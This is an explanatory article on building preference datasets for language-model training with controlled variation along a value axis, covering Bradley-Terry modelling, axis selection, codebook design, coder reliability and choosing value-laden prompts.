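# Building preference datasets with controlled variation along a value axis

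## What controlled variation along a value axis means

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one a human annotator preferred. Developers train large language models on these records because nobody can write a formula for everything people want from an answer.

In controlled variation along a value axis, the dataset builder picks a dimension between two opposed value positions, such as religious tradition and secular reason, and prepares responses at different points on it for annotators to compare. The dimension is the value axis, each end is a pole, and the distance between two compared responses is their value gap. The variation is controlled because the builder sets this gap deliberately and tries to keep the responses otherwise alike.

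### From choices to a trained model

To make one entry in the dataset, someone, often the annotator, writes a prompt. One or more language models then generate candidate responses, usually two to four, and the annotator picks one. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for a choice because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response, on a five- or eight-point scale, though training often reduces this to a win or loss. Lambert also notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, so it may still be wrong or far from what the annotator had hoped for.

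Developers have several ways of turning these records into a changed model:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers word by word. With a preference dataset, those answers are the chosen responses.
- A reward model is a second language model, fitted to the choices, that outputs a single number for how good a response is.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring responses likelier.
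- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a lighter variant of PPO according to *StatLLaMA* (2026), scores several responses to the same prompt and pushes the model towards those that beat the group's average.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

Most reward models, and DPO as well, rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

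P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other, and a response that scores 2 higher has an 88% probability. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Scores can depend on features of the things compared, an idea that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to work by Springall in 1973. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of two features, r = w·v + u·q. Here v is the response's position on the value axis, from 0 for wholly secular to 1 for wholly religious, and q stands for everything else that makes an answer better or worse. The builder wants to learn w. For two responses,

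r(A) − r(B) = w·(v(A) − v(B)) + u·(q(A) − q(B)).

If A and B sit at the same point on the axis, the term with w in it is zero, whatever w is, so choices between them can't distinguish annotators who differ only in w. Suppose one annotator likes religious replies (w = 2), another dislikes them just as much (w = −2), and they agree on everything else. They are equally likely to choose A when both replies are secular. When one reply is religious and the other is secular but equally good, the first annotator picks the religious one 88% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time.

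Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for any number of features. Their bound on the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But the bound measures error through a matrix of the products of the feature differences between the two responses, averaged over all pairs. If no pair differs in a feature, that feature's entries in the matrix are zero, and the bound puts no limit on the error in its weight, however many such pairs are compared. A pair's contribution also grows with the square of the difference, so a pair with half the value gap contributes a quarter as much.

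The proof assumes a fixed, known list of features, whereas real reward models keep adjusting theirs during training. In practice, then, a reward model trained on a dataset without value gaps will still score a religious and a secular reply differently, so its scores don't reveal that the data lacked this information. The annotators' choices did not determine this difference, which presumably comes from what the model learned earlier or from other features that accompany religious language.

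Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Training with the formula fits the choice probabilities only for the pairs that occur in the data, weighted by how often they occur. They identify two quantities that govern how well a reward model learns. The margin is the difference in score between two responses, and connectivity measures how well the comparisons in the data cover the differences that will matter in use. When the score is linear in the features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, and it is zero if some feature never varies within a pair.

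They also computed both quantities for four real datasets, trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, and tested all four models on general instruction-following comparisons from UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, had larger margins than SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit, but less than a quarter of its connectivity. The model trained on HH-RLHF reached 74% accuracy, compared with 78% for SHP. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which had the largest margins and middling connectivity, did best at 82%. This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is thin because there are only four datasets and they differ in many ways.

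### A worked example

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* using the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". Others would want a secular reply, such as "Remember that healing takes time".

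Suppose that 400 of 1,000 annotators would prefer the spiritual reply and 600 the secular one. The builder shows them two secular replies, one about giving grief time and one about calling a friend, and they split 550 to 450. That split measures their preference between patience and friendship. It would be the same if 900 of them preferred the spiritual reply, as long as their views on the two secular replies didn't change. With 100,000 annotators, the builder could estimate the 55% very precisely but still wouldn't know how many people prefer a spiritual reply. If the builder replaces one of the two secular replies with a spiritual one of similar quality, about 400 of the 1,000 annotators will choose it.

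An annotator who can explain a choice in writing might point out that neither reply mentioned prayer. Zhang and colleagues collected written explanations for 44% of the comparisons in their dataset, Community Alignment. But the standard training methods use only the choice, which can't record that objection. The example is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues found that current models, sampled in the ordinary way, seldom give a traditional reply.

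The dataset needs comparisons that link the two kinds of reply, as well as examples of each. If half the prompts come with two secular replies and the other half with two spiritual ones, no annotator ever weighs one kind against the other. Statisticians represent comparisons as a graph, with a line between any two items that someone has compared. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the data can determine the scores only if that graph is connected. In this example, the graph splits into two separate parts, so the data can be used to rank replies within each group but not to place both groups on a common scale. Reward models reduce this problem somewhat because they score features, so what they learn from one text can apply to another. Even so, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), their scores support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that are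 connected by similar training comparisons. The link can be indirect. If annotators compare a balanced reply with both a spiritual and a secular one, those comparisons connect the two groups, though the replies in each pair differ less.

### Prompts, responses, annotators and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions: prompts, responses given a prompt, and labels (the recorded choices) given both. The labels also depend on who is choosing, so it helps to treat the annotators as a fourth thing that can vary. Controlled variation concerns the prompts and responses, which are normally fixed before anyone collects a label. Together they determine what Movva and colleagues call the measurable preferences, meaning the features that differ between the responses in a pair. The expressed preferences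 are the subset of those features that predict the choices, and they depend on the annotators.

The distinction matters because builders who want to capture a range of values have often started with the annotators. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, recruited 1,500 people and recorded their backgrounds so that researchers could study how their preferences differ. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators and did not publish which annotator made each choice. A broad and well-documented pool is useful, but it cannot make two responses differ in the values they express. If both responses are secular, a devout annotator and an atheist can only record which secular response they prefer.

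A value gap can also mislead when there is no information about annotators. If half the annotators strongly want the spiritual reply and half strongly want the secular one, the pooled choices come out even, and a single reward model will estimate w at about zero, as if nobody cared. The disagreement is still in the data, and a researcher who knows which annotator made which choice can find it, whereas no later analysis can recover w if there was no gap. Community Alignment makes this easier because at least ten people judged the same candidates for 2,582 of its prompts, while PRISM has one annotator per prompt.

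Labels can also vary while the responses stay the same. People are inconsistent, which is why the Bradley-Terry model uses probabilities, and a researcher can also change labels after the fact. Movva and colleagues did this with data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which users had tended to favour an unsafe answer over a refusal, and switched the winner. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Relabelling can reverse a preference only when the responses already differ on the relevant value, as these did in whether they refused.

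### Values as against wording, style and quality

A dataset can look varied to a casual reader and still have no value gap, because almost any two responses differ in some way. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking before a presentation, who might get a brisk reply (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) or a sympathetic one. The replies differ in style, and annotators may well have firm views about which is better, but the replies don't differ at all on religion.

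A comparison of PRISM and Community Alignment suggests how this happens. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues used an automatic method to list how paired responses differed. They found that PRISM's responses varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model would answer at all, while Community Alignment's varied more in content and values. They attribute this to how the responses were generated. PRISM drew each response separately from a pool of 21 models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for a set of responses with diverse values. This explanation is likely but not established, because the datasets also differ in other ways, including which countries their annotators came from.

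Quality is harder to separate from values, because a difference in quality can look like a difference in values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that annotators seemed to be marking these responses down because sustainability had little to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

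A feature that varies together with the value in this way is a confound. In the linear model, suppose the spiritual reply is always 40 words longer than the secular one, and annotators attach a weight u to each extra word. We can then estimate only the sum w + 40u from the comparisons. A liking for faith and a liking for length produce identical data, so collecting more of the same comparisons will not separate them.

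One way to limit other differences between two replies is to write one and edit only its religious content to produce the other. Pukdee and colleagues caution that the Bradley-Terry model may suit such pairs badly, since it fits most naturally when the chosen and rejected responses arise independently. But under their theorem, the model still applies wherever the choice probabilities follow from a difference in scores, however the texts were produced. It therefore seems better to check the model's fit on edited pairs than to avoid them.

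### The order of work

1. Choose the value axis, and define its poles concretely enough that two readers would place the same response at the same end.
2. Select prompts to which both poles have a sensible answer. A message about bereavement qualifies, and a request to convert miles into kilometres does not.
3. Generate responses at different positions on the axis for each prompt.
4. Even out length, tone and quality between them, so that the value is the main thing left to choose on.
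5. Decide which responses will meet in a comparison, and how many prompts, comparisons and annotators the question needs.
6. Check that the intended gap is really there. Movva and colleagues recommend doing this before any labelling, which is the expensive step; a builder who finds the gap missing can still go back and generate new responses.
7. Collect the labels, keeping a record of which annotator made each choice, and train on the result.

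## Choosing the value axis and defining its ends

People disagree along a useful value axis, their disagreement affects what they want a model to write, and two readers can agree on where a given response falls. Dataset builders have taken axes from social science, a developer's written rules, records of real conversations and existing preference data. Axes from any of these sources need further work to meet all three requirements.

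### Where axes come from

The best-known axes from social science come from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel analyzed answers to questions such as how important God is in the respondent's life and whether abortion is justifiable. Using factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to go together, they identified two main dimensions. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and participation. Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture include individualism versus collectivism. Shalom Schwartz's theory lists 10 basic values, or 19 in a later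 version, and arranges them in a circle with values that tend to conflict, such as tradition and the search for novelty, on opposite sides.

These theories come with evidence that people differ and decades of survey results for comparison. But nobody designed them for chatbots, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is unclear how a general attitude in a survey translates into a preference for one response over another.

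A developer's written principles are closer to the decisions that a dataset might inform. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset, started from twelve principles in the Model Spec that could plausibly count as subjective, including "Be empathetic", "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view". If people disagree about one of these, the company knows which rule to reconsider.

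But a principle usually defines only one end of an axis. The opposite of "Be empathetic" might be bluntness, emotional distance or a focus on practical help, each of which would make a different axis. "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors", also on the list, has no opposite that anyone would defend. One way to find the missing end is to look at criteria that people propose themselves. In CoVal, about 1,000 participants from 19 countries rated criteria for a good response and could add their own. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides and another was to take a clear, one-sided stance. These could be the two ends of an axis. However, participants didn't see one another's additions, so an added criterion shows that someone holds a position but not how many people do.

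Records of real use show which values come up in practice. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. They used a language model to label the values expressed in Claude's responses, which gave 3,307 distinct values, and grouped these under five headings: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all the values expressed. Few of the theories of human values they examined included epistemic values such as logical coherence, but every value in Schwartz's theory seemed to have an equivalent in the new list.

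This source helps a builder match values to topics. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice. It is less helpful for finding values people disagree about, because the most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%), and few people want an unhelpful or unprofessional answer. The list also mainly describes values that one company's models already express. Huang and colleagues recorded users' values only when users stated them outright, and found none in 54.9% of the conversations.

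Existing preference data may be the most direct source of value axes, since it records what people chose. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer why the user had preferred the winning response, then merged the 4,469 distinct reasons into categories. Twenty-one categories, each present in at least 1% of the data, covered more than 89% of the reasons. The most frequent were clarity (48% of choices), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%). When 50 human raters checked the inferred reasons, they accepted them in more than 70% of answers and picked "other reasons" in about 8%.

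Few of the common categories are moral or cultural values. This doesn't show that users lack such preferences, since the paired responses may rarely have differed in those values. The models also ranged from weak to strong, so differences in clarity and accuracy were bound to be prominent. For someone building a dataset about values, the 21 categories are more useful as a list of things to hold constant than as candidate axes.

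It therefore seems best to start with social science or a developer's principles, because they offer positions people might contest, and then to use conversation records to check that the value comes up in ordinary use.

### Trying out candidate axes

Zhang and colleagues tested four candidate axes before building Community Alignment: the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, Hofstede's individualism versus collectivism, and traditional versus progressive views of gender roles and the family. They recruited about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States) on Remesh, a platform where participants can write answers and vote on one another's. Each participant evaluated ten prompts with responses the researchers had prepared to differ along these axes. Anyone who liked none of them could describe a better one. Participants also wrote their own preferred responses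 to four further prompts. The researchers then coded each written response by the values it reflected, including values outside the four axes.

The free writing let participants ask for values that none of the prepared responses expressed. The two Inglehart-Welzel axes stood out for distinguishing individuals' preferences, so the team prioritized them, using them for 70% of the prompt sets in the survey of 15,000 people that followed.

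The evidence for this choice is at most suggestive. The samples were small and unrepresentative, and each person saw only 14 prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each value came up or how much the coders agreed, and coders looking for four axes may overlook a fifth. Still, a trial with 1,000 people is small compared with a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons, and it could keep a builder from collecting that many on an axis few people care about.

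The larger survey suggests that a borrowed axis may not separate the same groups in a new dataset. Within each country, people's preferences spread widely along both Inglehart-Welzel axes, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. This is surprising because the axes are known for explaining differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts are responsible, since the World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, while their survey used everyday requests such as travel tips and help with writing.

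Another possibility is that the responses didn't express what the survey measures. One prompt asks how to explain computers to a beginner, and the reply labelled traditional likens a computer to a loom or a printing press. Preferring that comparison probably has little to do with religion or national pride. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, annotators from a country with traditional survey answers may not prefer traditional responses, so it is safer to collect enough choices from each annotator to estimate that person's position directly.

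### Poles that are not true opposites

An axis implies that a response closer to one pole is further from the other. Factor analysis doesn't guarantee this, because it finds answers that tend to go together across many respondents, and a single person or response can still combine things that usually don't occur together.

A single response can express both survival and self-expression values. In the definitions Zhang and colleagues used, survival values combine concern for economic and physical security with an ethnocentric outlook and low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values combine environmental protection, acceptance of foreigners, LGBTQ+ and gender equality, and a say in economic and political decisions. A response could recommend a secure job at a company that treats women fairly, and a coder would struggle to place it on an axis between the two.

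The labelled responses suggest how the axis worked in practice:

| Prompt | Reply labelled "survival" | Reply labelled "self-expression" |
|---|---|---|
| How to change a flat tyre | Offers a step-by-step guide to doing it safely | Presents the job as a meditative way to appreciate the car |
| Favourite travel destinations | Singapore and Switzerland, for safety and stability | Berlin, Tokyo and New Orleans, for artistic energy |
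| What to have for dinner | A quick pasta dish or stir-fry | Whatever cuisine satisfies a craving |
| How to do magic | Learn spells for protection, since mastery is "a matter of survival" | Use magic as a means of creative expression |

None of these replies touches on foreigners, equality or the environment. The magic reply matches only the literal meaning of the pole's name. Someone who picks the tyre guide may just want to change a tyre, so that choice doesn't show that they are intolerant, or even that they care unusually about security.

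Scoring the two poles separately on a trial batch can reveal the problem. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses on five separate scales. When participants rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time and as stereotypically biased 33.5% of the time. A single scale from toxic to emotionally aware would have hidden those combinations.

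If responses that score high on one pole nearly always score low on the other, a single axis is enough. If many score high on both or low on both, the builder can split the axis. For example, survival versus self-expression might become one axis for financial caution versus risk-taking and another for preference for one's own group versus openness to outsiders. The drawbacks are that the results no longer correspond to the World Values Survey and that each new axis needs its own prompts and comparisons.

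Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that standard datasets fail to capture even the largest known differences in values, and the broad axes were adequate for that. They say the axes don't cover all human preferences. Someone building a dataset to train a model has more reason to split the axes into narrower ones, because knowing that a person prefers "survival" responses gives little guidance about what the model should write for them.

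### Writing definitions that people can apply

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, apply measurement theory from the social sciences to datasets. They separate conceptualisation, defining the thing to be measured, from operationalisation, deciding what observable evidence counts as an instance of it. They reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Even a plain term can be operationalised in different ways. Two image datasets were both described as having diverse weather, but one distinguished nine kinds and the other three.

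Social scientists usually record such decisions in a codebook, a document that tells coders how to assign each label. Here, a coder decides where a response sits on the axis, while an annotator chooses which response they prefer. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), which tests language models as coders of political texts, describes a codebook entry as a label, a definition, clarifications of what the label includes and excludes, and optional examples that do and don't fit. According to the paper, researchers can't skip or automate preparing the codebook, because a label such as "protest" can have several reasonable definitions.

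The entry for a value axis needs to define both poles and a midpoint. If it defines only "traditional", coders will treat every other response as secular, even those unrelated to the subject. Zhang and colleagues scored secular-rational responses 1, balanced ones 0.5 and traditional ones 0. Either pole can be scored 1, but the choice has to stay fixed.

A balanced response expresses both values, which is different from expressing neither. On an axis from religious to secular, a reply that suggests both prayer and counselling belongs in the middle. A currency conversion expresses neither value, so scoring it 0.5 would wrongly count it as a moderate position. Coders therefore need a separate "not relevant" code that carries no score.

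Zhang and colleagues added something similar when they began comparing pairs of ordinary model responses, many of which were alike. They instructed the language model judging each pair to assign a code of 0 if the axis was irrelevant or both responses expressed the value equally. This code identifies pairs without a value gap, but recording the two cases separately would help a builder repair them, because an irrelevant axis may require a different prompt, while equal responses require new responses.

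### A worked codebook entry

The traditional pole of the Inglehart-Welzel axis also combines several values, including religion, national pride and deference to parents. The entry below covers only deference to parents. Two of its examples paraphrase replies that Zhang and colleagues prepared for the prompt "Help me talk to my mom", and the others are invented. The traditional end scores 1 because the linear model introduced earlier used 1 for the religious pole.

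| Part of the entry | Text for coders |
|---|---|
| Label | Parental authority against reasoned judgement |
| Question to answer | On what basis does the response advise the user to deal with a disagreement with a parent? |
| Parental authority (score 1) | The response treats the fact that someone is a parent as a reason to obey or defer to them. |
| Reasoned judgement (score 0) | The response treats the parent's view as one among others, to be judged on reasons and evidence. |
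| Balanced (score 0.5) | The response gives weight both to the parent's position as a parent and to the user's own judgement, and neither clearly prevails. |
| Not relevant (no score) | The response relies on neither basis. |
| Include | Implied deference counts. "She raised you, so let her decide" is parental authority even though it doesn't mention obedience. |
| Exclude | Politeness, warmth and a calm tone are not parental authority. A numbered list or a technical tone is not reasoned judgement. Code religious advice under its own axis. |
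| Example, score 1 | Show respect and deference, because she is your parent and deserves obedience and gratitude. |
| Example, score 0 | Treat the conversation as a problem to solve together, gather information and judge possible solutions on their merits. |
| Example, score 0.5 | Give her wishes extra weight because she is your mother, but make your own decision if her reasons don't persuade you. |
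| Example, not relevant | Choose a quiet moment and start by asking how her day went. |
| If in doubt | Code the main advice and ignore passing remarks. If two codes still seem equally good, mark the response for discussion. |

Zhang and colleagues' balanced reply to this prompt advises the user to be honest about their feelings while respecting the mother's perspective and boundaries. This is a reasonable midpoint on their broad axis, but a coder using the entry above would probably mark it "not relevant", because people also owe friends and colleagues that kind of respect. Neither code is wrong, but a dataset that mixed the two definitions would have value gaps of uncertain size.

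Their published labels also contain some mistakes that checking them against written definitions should catch. For the prompt "What capabilities do you have?", two of the three prepared responses are labeled secular-rational and none is labeled traditional. An early version of the instructions for the survival axis described the response with less self-expression as "more traditional", which is a pole of the other axis.

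### Checking reliability and validity

Reliability means that a measurement gives consistent results. The usual test is to have two people code the same responses independently. The share on which they agree can mislead, because coders who mostly use one code will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders agree on 85% of responses and use only the two pole codes. If each uses the codes equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If each codes 90% of responses as secular, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and kappa is only 0.17. Current models mostly give secular-rational responses, so a trial on ordinary output would resemble the second case. The coders should therefore practise on a batch that includes plenty of responses written for each pole, as well as balanced and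 irrelevant ones.

Values are hard to code consistently. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In Ali and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 for ratings of toxicity, even among raters who shared a gender, ethnicity or political leaning. Those raters were giving their own opinions, so some of the disagreement reflected real differences of opinion. Coders using a codebook answer a narrower question about what a text advises, so they should agree more closely. Content analysts usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. If coders fall short of that, the builder can discuss the disputed cases with them, revise the codebook entry and test it on new responses.

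Applying the same standard to annotators would be harmful. Zhao and colleagues warn that majority votes and demands for agreement can erase minority views when the purpose is to capture a range of perspectives. Annotators' disagreement about which response is better may be what the builder set out to record, whereas coders' disagreement about where a response sits on the axis probably means the definition needs work.

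Consistent coders can still be measuring the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture, and a builder can look for evidence of it in several ways:

- Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole concept. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives the example of a measure of dialect diversity that includes only a few of the major dialects. A "traditional" pole whose responses all concern hard work would have the same fault.
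- Concurrent validity concerns whether the measure separates groups already known to differ. The similarity between countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey looks like a failure on this test, at least if everyday prompts ought to bring out the differences found in the World Values Survey.
- Convergent validity concerns whether different measures of the same concept agree. A builder could ask annotators a few questions from the original survey and see whether those with traditional answers choose traditional responses more often.
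- Discriminant validity concerns whether the measure stays unrelated to things it should have nothing to do with. Scores for parental authority shouldn't rise with the length of a response.

Nearly half (48.5%) of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed were judged by how well a model performed after training on them. That is weak evidence that a dataset contains the intended variation, because a model can improve by learning a shortcut in the data. The builder also gets this evidence after paying for the labels, whereas a trial of the codebook needs only two coders and a batch of responses.

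## Selecting prompts on which the value makes a difference

A request for help with a eulogy is a useful prompt for varying religiosity, because a devout writer and a secular one would both write sensible but different drafts. They would give the same answer to a question about how to register a death, although it also concerns bereavement. Factual prompts like that one use up the labelling budget without producing responses that differ on the value.

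Suppose that the value can affect the responses to only 30% of the prompts, and that the responses to all the others fall at the same point on the axis. The builder then needs more than three times as many comparisons to estimate the weight w in the linear model as well as they could if the value affected the responses to every prompt.

When Zhang and colleagues prepared the 60 everyday prompts for their five-country survey, they had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model write responses to each prompt along each of four candidate axes. They then favoured the axis on which the responses were most clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. This is a practical way to check whether a value can make a difference to the response, and it needs no annotators. But the best of four axes may still suit a prompt poorly, which is probably how a request for help with a flat tyre came to represent survival against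 self-expression. A builder with a single axis can be stricter and drop any prompt whose responses are not clearly distinct and equally plausible.

### Asking people for value-laden prompts

The simplest way to get prompts about values is to ask annotators for them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations, two of each type below. Participants picked the type before writing their opening prompt.

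| Conversation type | What to talk about | Conversations | Topics it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | 3,113 (38.9%) | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values-guided | "something important to you or that represents your values" | 2,460 (30.7%) | Relationships, job search, religion and spirituality |
| Controversy-guided | "something controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country" | 2,438 (30.4%) | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel-Palestine conflict, abortion |

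The shares are uneven because some participants misunderstood the instructions, lost count or had technical problems. An algorithm grouped 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topic clusters and left the rest unassigned. Conversation type was significantly related to every topic except climate change, so a single sentence of instruction changes what people write about. It is less reliable for getting prompts where a value can affect the response. Kirk and colleagues caution that the types don't correspond perfectly to how subjective a prompt is, and someone who cares about immigration may just ask for a statistic.

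Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, ran into this problem when they wanted questions that would reveal a model's values. They call a prompt value-laden if it requires a normative judgement and not just factual recall. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" qualifies, and "What is the current immigration rate?" doesn't. Because many of PRISM's prompts were purely factual, they cut the collection down to a set called V-PRISM:

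1. GPT-4o rephrased each prompt as a question, changing as little as possible.
2. An algorithm grouped the questions into 22 clusters by meaning, and GPT-4o named the clusters.
3. The researchers picked 11 clusters on which people's values clearly differ, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. These held 3,181 prompts.
4. GPT-4o answered yes or no to "Does the given question reflect a value-based issue with multiple perspectives?", and the researchers kept the questions that got a yes.
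5. They drew 50 questions at random from each cluster, which made 550.

Bhatia and colleagues say they started with 8,100 value-guided prompts. Only 2,460 of PRISM's 8,011 conversations are values-guided, so they probably started with all three conversation types.

The yes-or-no question in step 4 is broader than most builders need. People can hold many perspectives on a prompt about the death penalty, and their preferred answers may still reveal little about, say, individualism against collectivism. Someone building a dataset around one axis could instead ask the model whether people at the two poles would want different answers, and check a sample of its judgments by hand.

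### Annotators' own prompts and fixed prompts

When annotators write their own prompts, they know what they wanted from the answer, and the prompts reflect things they care about. But different people ask about different things. After allowing for conversation type, Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones, and participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

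Letting annotators choose their own prompts can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose that religious annotators mostly ask about faith and secular annotators mostly ask about job applications. Mostly, only the religious annotators will see responses that differ on religion, so the dataset will record their preferences on that axis and almost nothing about the secular annotators' preferences. Large collections reduce this problem because some people will happen to ask the same thing. For example, PRISM has a cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

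Fixed prompts let people from every group judge the same requests. Community Alignment uses them for part of its dataset. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write requests in six areas of use: writing, information, recommendations, life advice, planning, and curiosity about AI. They chose these areas because their survey had found the most variation in preferences there. Some of the first drafts were too generic, so they had the model add detail. For example, a request for help with a company culture statement might become one for a luxury hair salon chain. This produced 1,146 English prompts, which professional translators put into the other languages.

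The instructions for writing these prompts ruled out politics, physical and mental health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. That probably reduced refusals, but it also removed many of the subjects on which values conflict most openly. People may also judge responses to fixed prompts by different criteria than they would use for their own requests, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their survey. It therefore seems sensible to collect preferences on both kinds of prompt, using the fixed prompts to compare people and the annotators' own prompts to check whether the same preferences appear when they ask for something they want.

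With either kind, the builder can stratify the prompts by dividing them into groups and setting how many to take from each. V-PRISM, for example, has 50 questions per topic. A plain random draw would have left the small clusters with few questions. Stratified results no longer reflect how often each topic comes up in real use, though reweighting can partly restore that.

### Placing prompts at set levels

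A builder may also want to know how preferences change as a prompt becomes more contentious, and this requires prompts at several levels of a dimension such as harmfulness. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) made such a set for *PluriHarms*, a study of how harmful people consider different requests to an AI system. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test, ranging from 0 (completely benign) to 1 (unambiguously harmful) while preserving the core meaning, for a total of 62,612 prompts.

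A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate sets and keeps the better ones, then selected 150 prompts. The target was 24% of prompts at level 0.5, 20% each at 0.4 and 0.6, and progressively fewer towards the ends, with 1% each at 0 and 1. The target also included an even spread across kinds of harmful action, harmful effects and human values.

One hundred people in the United States rated every prompt from 0 to 100. The correlation between the intended level and the ratings was 0.59, so a level of 0.6 from a model is a useful but loose guide to how people will see the prompt. Three neighbouring levels in the middle supplied 64% of the prompts, and an even spread might have produced a higher correlation.

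PluriHarms covers two dimensions, harm and human agreement, but Li and colleagues could set only harm in advance. They had to measure agreement from the ratings, which varied most between people at harm levels 0.4 to 0.8. A builder who wants contested prompts can use a similar method on a small scale by writing prompts across the whole range of harm, collecting a few ratings of each, and keeping those on which people differ.

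Participants in PluriHarms rated prompts and never chose between responses, so it isn't a preference dataset. A builder can still use its method of rewriting one prompt at several levels, which holds the topic steady while the level changes. Li and colleagues kept at most two versions of any original prompt, which lost most of this advantage. Keeping every version of fewer originals would be better for comparing levels.

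### Setting two values against each other

Another approach is to write requests that force a model to favour one value over another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find gaps and contradictions in the written principles that developers give their models. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values in *Values in the Wild* and had three models write a request for each pair. In one request, which sets task adherence against business optimisation, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

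The models also wrote leading versions of each request, in which the user already favours one of the values. After discarding refusals and incomplete outputs, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, which twelve models then answered. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and matched every response to a point on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking the larger of the figures for the two values. They counted 1.5 or more as high, the result when six models score 3 and six score 6. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

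If models disagree this much without being told to, the prompt evidently leaves room for the value, which is a good reason to keep it. Agreement alone isn't a good reason to drop a prompt, however. All twelve models might give a bereaved user a secular reply, and a filter based on disagreement would then discard the prompt, even though many annotators might have wanted something else. Before dropping a prompt, the builder should ask a model for a response at each pole and see whether both make sense.

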